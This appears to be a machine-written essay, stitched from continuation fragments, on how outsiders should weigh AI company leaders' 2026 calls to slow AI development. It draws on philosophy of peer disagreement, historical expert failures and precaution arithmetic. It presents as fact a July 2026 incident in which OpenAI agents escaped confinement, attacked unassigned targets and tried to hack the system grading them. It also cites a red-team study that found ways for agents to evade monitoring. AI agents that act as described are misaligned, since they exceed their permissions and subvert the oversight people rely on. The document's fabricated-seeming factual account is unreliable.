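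Zuckerberg and Huang agreed with the four leaders that a company with an unsafe product should hold it back. They objected to coordination and new laws, so their refusal is weak evidence that they thought current systems were safe. Meta was also divided, as Thiokol was before the Challenger launch, so an outsider could hear different positions depending on whom they asked. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter in a personal capacity and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

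Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed about the danger itself. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the July incident was "totally preventable", because OpenAI had confined its agents badly and they were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. Amodei contradicts this in his essay, writing that the agents attacked targets that they were not asked to attack and that had nothing to do with their task, and that they tried to hack the system that graded them. Bad confinement would explain how the agents got out, but not why they chose those targets. Most disputes about AI risk are about forecasts, but this one is about what happened, so investigators with access to the agents' records can settle it.

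In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI advances gradually in many fields and so could not suddenly take over. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report, reports that he also said that, outside mathematics and software, present systems only reproduce existing knowledge. But the software exception matters most to Amodei's first argument, because writing software is a large part of building better AI.

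Microsoft's Satya Nadella took a middle position. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Chinese developers did not join the call. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that people in China probably felt the risks much less strongly than Americans did, and that Chinese companies first had to catch up. He expected Chinese companies to reach the same judgement as the American leaders once Chinese technology was good enough, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发*, 2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the Chinese government, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

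### How independent the endorsements were

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to Amodei by name. Their endorsements would have added almost nothing if they had only been following him, but at least two of them had taken similar positions earlier. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a proposal for regulating advanced AI in the previous five weeks, with "remarkably similar prescriptions". Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would support international ways of deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. Musk had been voicing concerns about AI for years.

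This record makes simple copying unlikely, but it also means that the endorsements added little new information, since anyone who had read the July proposals already knew roughly what three of the four thought. Those proposals weren't fully independent either, because the three companies watch one another closely and the US government had just intervened twice to restrict or delay access to advanced models. The employees' letter was not a separate source, because Amodei signed it and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

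All four leaders had also seen the same attack in July and faced the same politicians. Berkowitz notes that midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators wanted to act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The July attack is real evidence of danger, but an outsider should count it once rather than four times. The election is not evidence of danger, since it would have been held in November either way.

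Political pressure cannot explain everything, because Meta faced it too and refused. A single refusal ruled out the suspected common cause in the example of four developers who all warn, but Meta's shows only that companies could resist the pressure, which may have been stronger on OpenAI and Anthropic after the July attack and Coxon's resignation. There was also pressure against endorsing the essay, because doing so meant disagreeing with President Trump. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns.

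The best reason to treat the leaders' views as independent is that each company can see its own unreleased models and its rivals cannot. Amodei reported similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and said that AI was speeding up its research too. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had separately found the same things, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than four people's reactions to one attack. But Musk's and Hassabis's short posts gave no findings from their own companies.

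Xu's remark offers some indirect support, because he opposed slowing down but still expected companies to grow more worried as their models improved. The remark was also convenient for him, since it justified catching up first.

### Motives for warning and for reassuring

David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

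In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Withholding the chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, whether or not it improved safety.

*美国AI减速论暗战背后* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, suggests a separate motive for each company. Anthropic would profit if its safety methods became the industry standard, OpenAI needed relief from the cost of building data centres, and Musk wanted time to catch up. These motives partly conflict, because a slowdown can't both protect Anthropic's lead and let Musk's company close the gap. But since nobody had defined "slow", each leader could endorse the version that suited his company.

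Huang said that the people warning about AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he did not know what they were. He also claimed that they wanted relief from existing laws. This claim has some basis, because competitors who agree to limit their speed may break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

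Critics also accuse AI companies of "doom marketing", or advertising how powerful their products are by calling them dangerous. Amodei responded in a June interview, which The News International describes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). He said that he always discusses ways to address the risks, and that three-second clips on social media make his warnings look like a stunt. His message was that "no doom is coming", but that people should see the risks in advance. He was responding largely to criticism about job losses, and his reply is incomplete because a company could offer remedies and still gain from the publicity.

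LeCun unintentionally gives a better reason to think the warnings are sincere. He thinks Amodei is "deluded", but he also calls talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the warnings hurt the companies, which makes insincerity less likely. Forlini also cites a report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People don't usually do that for publicity. LeCun's explanation is that many of them belong to the effective altruism movement. If so, their fear would be sincere but would partly reflect who chooses to work at these organisations.

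The people offering reassurance had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race requires, and would lose sales if Washington restricted exports further. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, competes with the companies he criticises, and he argues that the industry needs a new kind of AI system. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the call to a desire for "market dominance", but Chinese state media had an interest in criticising a national rival. An outsider who ignores Amodei because he owns shares in Anthropic should ignore Huang for the same reason.

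### Whether the companies would slow down unasked

Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He was in effect asking for a costly signal, a statement or act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not believe what it conveys. Delaying a model can be such a signal because the company may lose customers, while a social media post puts little at risk.

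But Sacks's test is much better at confirming sincerity than at exposing insincerity. Suppose a company that sincerely wanted a slower race would slow down alone only 20% of the time, because it feared losing to its rivals, and an insincere company would do so 2% of the time. Slowing down would then multiply the odds that the company was sincere by ten. Carrying on would barely change them, multiplying them by about 0.8 (0.8 ÷ 0.98). The employees' letter had already described this competitive pressure.

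OpenAI had partly passed Sacks's test before he set it. Axios (2026) reported that in August the company paused some model work after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. By November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. A few days before the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Amodei's essay a month later was therefore a change of position, which makes it more informative than a repeat of an old one.

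Altman also announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The announcement came from an interview he had given the day before, so he was not responding to the published essay. The postponement is a more costly signal than his post. But OpenAI can still sell shares later, and companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

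Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By Altman's reasoning, going public should make careful work harder, because public shareholders expect growth. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These releases are not evidence that the company slowed down, though it may still have moved more slowly than it could have.

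The companies have been more willing to let outsiders in. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals or the government, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access can be very useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described a three-week test of the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. Evaluators can also confirm that a company has slowed down, but admitting them does not itself slow development.

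Anthropic's clearest answer to Sacks came in Amodei's second essay, at the end of November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training at the company. This is the kind of act Sacks asked for, and it counts in favour of Anthropic's sincerity. How much it counts depends on how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Since the news came eleven days after Anthropic went public, it probably did not lower the price at which the company sold its shares.

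*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Even if outsiders knew for certain that the leaders were sincere, the leaders could still be wrong. Suppose they would come to believe in a serious danger 70% of the time if it was real and 40% of the time if it wasn't. Knowing for certain that they believed in it would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. An outsider who had put the probability of the danger at 20% would raise it to about 30%. To raise it further, the outsider would need to know what evidence the leaders had seen.

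Some employees seem more worried than their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. These employees are close to the systems and could lose their jobs for speaking to a reporter. But colleagues who weren't worried had less reason to talk, so we can't tell from two dozen sources how common the fear is.

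Withholding a model would also be an ambiguous signal, because the company would lose sales but could still use the model to build a stronger one. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Outsiders would need to know whether the company had stopped using the model for research, and only its employees and embedded evaluators could tell them.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*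 (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Nearly three months after agreeing to slow down, the two companies still had not agreed on how to measure speed. But their argument about it was more useful to outsiders than the posts of 12 September, because other researchers can check Kaplan's objections and compare the figures with those of other companies.

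## Deference, discounting and structured disagreement compared

Most outsiders won't check Anthropic's perplexity figures or Kaplan's objections to the measure, but they still have to decide what to make of four company leaders who agree that AI should slow down, and of others who refuse. They can adopt the shared view, disregard it because of the speakers' motives, or try to find out how each speaker reached it. There are serious arguments for all three responses.

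### The case for deference

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, under which you must give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Someone is your peer on a question if, before thinking the question through, you would expect that if you disagreed, you would both be equally likely to be wrong.

Elga's main argument is that favouring your own verdicts would make you confident, without evidence, that you are the better judge. Suppose you and a friend disagree about the winners of 100 close horse races, and nobody tells you the results. If you were 70% confident in your own verdict each time, you would have to be more than 99.9% confident that you had been right more often than your friend. But you have learned only that the two of you disagree, which can't show that you are the better judge.

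If 99 peers have judged independently, your own view should count for only a hundredth of the total, and Elga accepts this. For example, if 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer and you get a different one, you should believe theirs.

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that averaging your view with other people's is also the right policy in practice, and that experts' views deserve far more weight than your own. Errors partly cancel when estimates are averaged, so the average of 100 independent estimates typically has a tenth of the error of a single estimate. The benefit is much smaller if the errors are correlated.

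People often reject expert opinion because they have found a bias in it. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Someone who thinks ideology distorts economics may be just as ideological as the economists, and the economists will still know more. Many people leave an introductory economics course with what seems a decisive argument against the minimum wage, but a poll of 38 economists found them about evenly divided on whether it would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. The economists all know the introductory argument, so presumably they also know something else.

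Trusting your own reading over the experts' can make you wrong more often. Suppose a careful amateur is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, the expert majority is right about 85%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the amateur is right only 21% of the time. Lewis thinks that even gifted contrarians are wrong more often than not, although they do better than chance.

Deference works less well when everybody practises it. In Lewis's example, Adam puts the chance that a tree is an oak at 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each put it at 40%, so the average is 53%. But if Beatrice hears Adam first and moves to 60%, anyone who then averages the three opinions gets 60%, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lewis therefore wants people to publish their own impression separately from what they believe after taking other people's views into account.

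A commenter on Lewis's essay reports an unpublished simulation of the same problem. In it, people guess a cow's weight in turn, and each mixes their own observation with the average guess so far. Individual guesses are most accurate when the average counts for about 78% of each guess, but the more people defer, the more slowly the group approaches the true weight.

Deference also gives little guidance on the deepest disagreements. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about many related questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion and need not give Beth's view equal weight. People who disagree about AI could reason the same way about each other. For example, someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments need not treat someone who relies on them as a peer.

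A policy of deference may also undermine itself. Lewis admits that only a minority of philosophers accept a view as strong as his, so anyone who followed it consistently would apparently have to abandon it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that a view can avoid this contradiction by recommending compromise on many matters but not on disagreement itself. Lewis makes a similar exception, which he calls inelegant.

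### The case for discounting

Experts may also stay calm because everyone else is calm. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

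Suppose someone outside a room thinks there is a 20% chance of smoke inside, then learns that none of the three people in the room has reported any. If each of them would independently report smoke 75% of the time, their silence should lower the estimate to 0.4%. But if real groups stay silent five times out of eight when there is smoke, the estimate should fall only to about 14%. That rate comes from only eight groups, so the 14% is imprecise, but it is still far higher than 0.4%.

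Yudkowsky points out that visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know nobody will think them foolish for leaving. He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because any sign of danger will be open to dispute. If so, people who wait for experts to agree may wait until it is too late.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. However, Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts failed, and he acknowledges that other people said "decades" when it really was decades.

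Yudkowsky's best evidence suggests how little thought may lie behind a shared forecast. At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50–60%. Within months a new paper reached 70%, which did not prove the forecast wrong but made it look much less safe.

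The events of September 2026 fit part of this argument. Three leaders endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei's essay, perhaps because doing so had become easier. But there was still no alarm that everyone accepted, since LeCun disputed even what the agents in the July attack had done.

All of this is a reason to give experts' calm less weight, but not to believe the opposite of what they say. Conformity and bad motives usually only move the likelihood ratio towards 1. Lewis adds that even badly motivated experts are seldom worse than chance. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works, and that evidence is easier to get if the drug does work.

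Agreement counts against a claim only when people are more likely to agree on it if it is false. For example, suppose a company that has found a fault in its product has a 30% chance of suddenly announcing that the product is safe, while a company that has found nothing has a 10% chance, because it has no reason to raise the subject. The announcement then triples the odds that the company has found a fault.

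Outsiders should also question their own suspicions. A review in The Philosopher reports Ballantyne's argument that people who tend to see others as biased may do so because they fail to notice their own biases.

### Why the reasons still count

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a claim is true, but two peers misread it, one estimating 70% and the other 90%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that two people can make a badly supported belief reasonable just by averaging their estimates.

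Kelly does not think you can ignore your peers, though. If several colleagues independently examine a mathematician's sound proof and declare it faulty, the mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it. As more peers judge independently, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh everything else, but Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

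Elga would reply that Kelly's advice is hard to follow, because the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as the person who didn't. But Kelly agrees that an outsider who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80% can reasonably settle on 50%. The outsider can do better only by learning what the two people based their figures on.

This is the best argument for structured disagreement. If organisers collect everyone's estimates before the experts hear one another, Beatrice's 40% stays on the record and nobody counts Adam twice. If the experts must then give reasons, outsiders can notice that ten of them cite the same study. And if they must name a result that would change their minds, as Yudkowsky in effect asked the panel to do, outsiders can see which forecasts rest on a worked-out view.

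Structured disagreement does not remove errors that experts share because of their training, just as keeping the student programmers apart did not make their faults independent. It also takes time and needs willing experts, while anyone can defer or discount in a few seconds.

### When distrust divides a field

Distrust can do lasting damage even among honest researchers. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated groups of 2 to 20 researchers choosing between two actions, such as medical treatments. The researchers all know that A works half the time. B works more often, but they don't know whether it is better or worse than A. In each round they try whichever they think is better, share their results with the whole group and update their beliefs.

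The researchers trust a result less if it comes from someone who disagrees with them. Let d be the difference between two researchers' probabilities that B is better, and let p be how likely the listener thought the result was beforehand. The listener's confidence that the reported result is real is

1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p),

where m sets how quickly trust falls. The listener's new belief is then

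confidence × (belief if the result is real) + (1 − confidence) × (belief if it is not).

When m × d reaches 1, the listener's confidence is p, so the report has no effect. If m is 2, for example, a listener ignores anyone whose probability differs from their own by 0.5 or more.

Without distrust, the simulated group always reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With distrust, across all the settings tried, it split permanently in 50% of runs, agreed on the truth in 40% and agreed on the wrong answer in 10%. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings. They also count a single permanent holdout as a split.

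In one of their examples, two researchers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is better than A. The first tries B, which works seven times out of ten. Both become more confident in B, but the first rises to 0.88 and the second only to 0.45. The gap between them has grown, and the second now trusts the first even less. The second researcher still prefers A, and trying A reveals nothing about B, so only other people's results could change their mind.

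O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which researchers treat a result from someone very different as evidence for the opposite conclusion. This simulates reversing experts' views because of who they are. It usually left more researchers with the wrong belief than ignoring the results did.

Everyone in these simulations reports honest data, so we can't conclude from them that distrust is always harmful. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954 and used to selectively share misleading results. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner included a biased source like this in a model and found that researchers in it do better if they can learn to ignore the source.

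It is hard to know whom to ignore. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others'. But that rule could have led people to distrust Clair Patterson, whose estimates of natural lead levels were far below everyone else's because the other laboratories were contaminated. They also suggest having a neutral group review the evidence, which looks safer, provided the group can examine how each side got its data.

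Elga's version of deference carries a similar risk. He says that in practice it means deferring most to people who share your views on related questions. He also thinks everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but this would help only if people update on what they hear.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What people agreed on | Sources of dependence | Speakers' interest | Could outsiders check? | Later verdict |
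|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | No proven danger to the public | One laboratory's data | Sales of the additive | Partly, from published objections | Wrong about safety |
| Igniting the atmosphere | A bomb could not do it | Secrecy and shared theory | Completing the bomb | Hardly, until 1946 | Right |
| Castle Bravo | A yield of about 6 megatons | One laboratory | A successful test | No | Wrong: 15 megatons |
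| Challenger | Ready to launch | Managers spoke for engineers | A customer and a schedule | Only by asking the engineers | Wrong |
| Recombinant DNA | Pause, then resume with safeguards | A public vote against a deadline | Lost research, but also self-protection | Yes, through slow experiments | Little danger found; value of the pause disputed |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody should make them | One argument that spread from person to person | Some gave up a research goal | Only parts of the argument | Open |
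| Year 2000 bug | Serious harm was possible | Fear of blame | Repair contracts | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Faults real; forecasts of disruption abroad wrong |
| Ozone | CFCs could destroy it | Shared models | Manufacturers gained from doubt | Yes, by measuring the air | Right, but models missed the Antarctic hole |
| Surveys of AI researchers | AI deserves some concern; no agreed probability | Wording and who replied | Careers in AI | Not yet | Open |
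| AI forecasting contests | AI would progress more slowly than it did; no agreement on extinction | Recruitment and shared starting points | Reputation | Only short-run forecasts | Progress underestimated; danger open |
| Company leaders, 2026 | AI should develop more slowly | The same attack and the same politics | Favourable rules, but possible lost sales | Partly, through embedded evaluators | Open |

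An outsider who deferred to the official view would have been right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but wrong about leaded petrol, the Castle Bravo test and the Challenger launch. An outsider who deferred on ozone in 1984 would have been right about the chemistry but unprepared for the Antarctic hole.

Discounting would have worked best on leaded petrol. Without the industry's reassurance, the outsider would have fallen back on what other trades knew about lead dust. It would have failed in 1945, because the physicists wanted to finish their bomb but were still right. It would not have helped with Castle Bravo, since the designers had no obvious motive to underestimate the explosion. Someone who dismissed every warning about the year 2000 because consultants were selling repairs would have been right to doubt the forecasts for Italy, but might also have left a missile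 system unable to fire.

Structured disagreement would have been quick and useful the night before Challenger's launch. NASA could have asked each Thiokol engineer privately for a recommendation and a reason, and would at least have learned that Boisjoly and Thompson objected. In 1925, asking experts for separate written opinions on leaded petrol would have exposed doubts that some expressed only privately. It could not have settled whether leaded petrol was safe, because nobody could yet measure natural lead levels reliably.

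In other cases, structured disagreement would have been too slow. Scientists proposed the ozone theory in 1974, but the flights that identified the cause of the Antarctic hole took place in 1987, so a government that waited for them would have let CFCs build up for thirteen years. Polling the Castle Bravo designers separately would probably have been useless, because they seem to have agreed sincerely. Only a calculation or experiment that did not share their error could have helped, and secrecy left few people able to attempt one.

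Eight weeks of organised argument about AI barely changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk, and AI may advance a long way before the named tests produce results. Outsiders can still learn something before the disagreement is resolved. Within days of 12 September 2026, a government could have asked each company separately what its unreleased models had done and how much they were speeding up research. The answers would have shown whether the four leaders had separate evidence or were all relying on the same evidence.

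### Famous failures and false alarms

These cases cannot show how often experts are right, because people tend to remember the ones that went wrong. Suppose experts judge 1,000 technologies safe and are right about 950. If historians write about 40% of the failures and 2% of the successes, they will describe 20 failures and 19 successes. A reader would think experts are wrong about half the time, when they are wrong 5% of the time.

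Hindsight also makes the failures look easier to avoid. Yudkowsky notes that we now know which signs mattered and what each one meant, while people at the time saw many ambiguous signs. Edsall's objections to Kehoe's control groups stand out today because Patterson later proved them right. An observer in 1925 would have read them alongside other objections that came to nothing.

Collections of ignored warnings have the same problem. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that its 2001 report on late responses to early warnings had left out false positives, precautionary regulations that later turned out to be unnecessary. A later volume included a review meant to fill this gap, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. According to a summary by The Nature Institute, the review covered 88 cases in which someone had claimed there was no real risk. Hansen and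 Tickner accepted only four as false positives.

This is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, not a random sample. The definition also counts a warning as false only if a government regulated and the regulation proved unnecessary. That excludes false alarms that governments ignored and alarms whose danger is still uncertain. It is much harder to show that a chemical never harms anyone than to find some harm, so the definition favours whoever gave the warning.

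The review also appeared in a volume that argues for precaution. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to vested interests and to scientists who are too attached to conventional ideas. The volume's position does not make the classifications wrong, but it is a reason to have a second team, including some critics of precaution, classify the same 88 cases without seeing the first team's answers. To estimate how often warnings are false, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known.

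### Acting on a weak signal

People leave a building when the alarm rings even though there is usually no fire, because leaving costs a few minutes and staying could cost their lives. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the danger × loss × share of the loss it prevents > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a new AI system will cause $10 billion of damage. Delaying its release for a month of tests would cost $75 million and halve the expected damage. At 1%, the delay would prevent $50 million of damage on average, so it isn't worth the cost.

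Then four developers warn about the system. If there is a 20% chance that a common cause would have made them all warn anyway, their warnings have a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, as in the earlier example. The regulator's estimate rises only to about 2.5%, but the delay now saves about $126 million on average and is clearly worthwhile. The regulator can therefore order the delay while still believing that the system is almost certainly harmless.

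The same warnings don't justify everything the developers might ask for. A five-year ban that cost $2 billion and prevented 90% of the damage would be worthwhile only if the probability of the danger were above about 22%. Four fully independent warnings, with a ratio of 51, would raise the estimate from 1% to 34% and justify the ban. Whether the warnings share a common cause therefore matters a great deal for the ban but hardly at all for the delay.

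A good policy of this kind will produce many apparent mistakes. If the regulator ordered a delay after each of 40 such warnings, the delays would cost $3 billion in total, and about one of them would address a real danger and save $5 billion. The other 39 would look like false alarms. Critics could correctly say that each of those 39 was unnecessary, but they would be wrong to reject the policy, because the one useful delay would save more than all 40 cost.

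The calculation is less reliable when the possible loss is human extinction, because if the loss is large enough, it seems to justify almost any precaution, however weak the evidence of danger. The regulator then has to ask whether the precaution creates serious risks of its own, for example by delaying medicines or handing the lead to a less careful developer.

Developers could also exploit a regulator who always responds to weak warnings. If a company can delay its rival's product just by calling it dangerous, it will do so whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio of such a warning would fall towards 1, the estimate would return to 1%, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile. The regulator could make warnings more informative by also delaying the product of the company that gives the warning.
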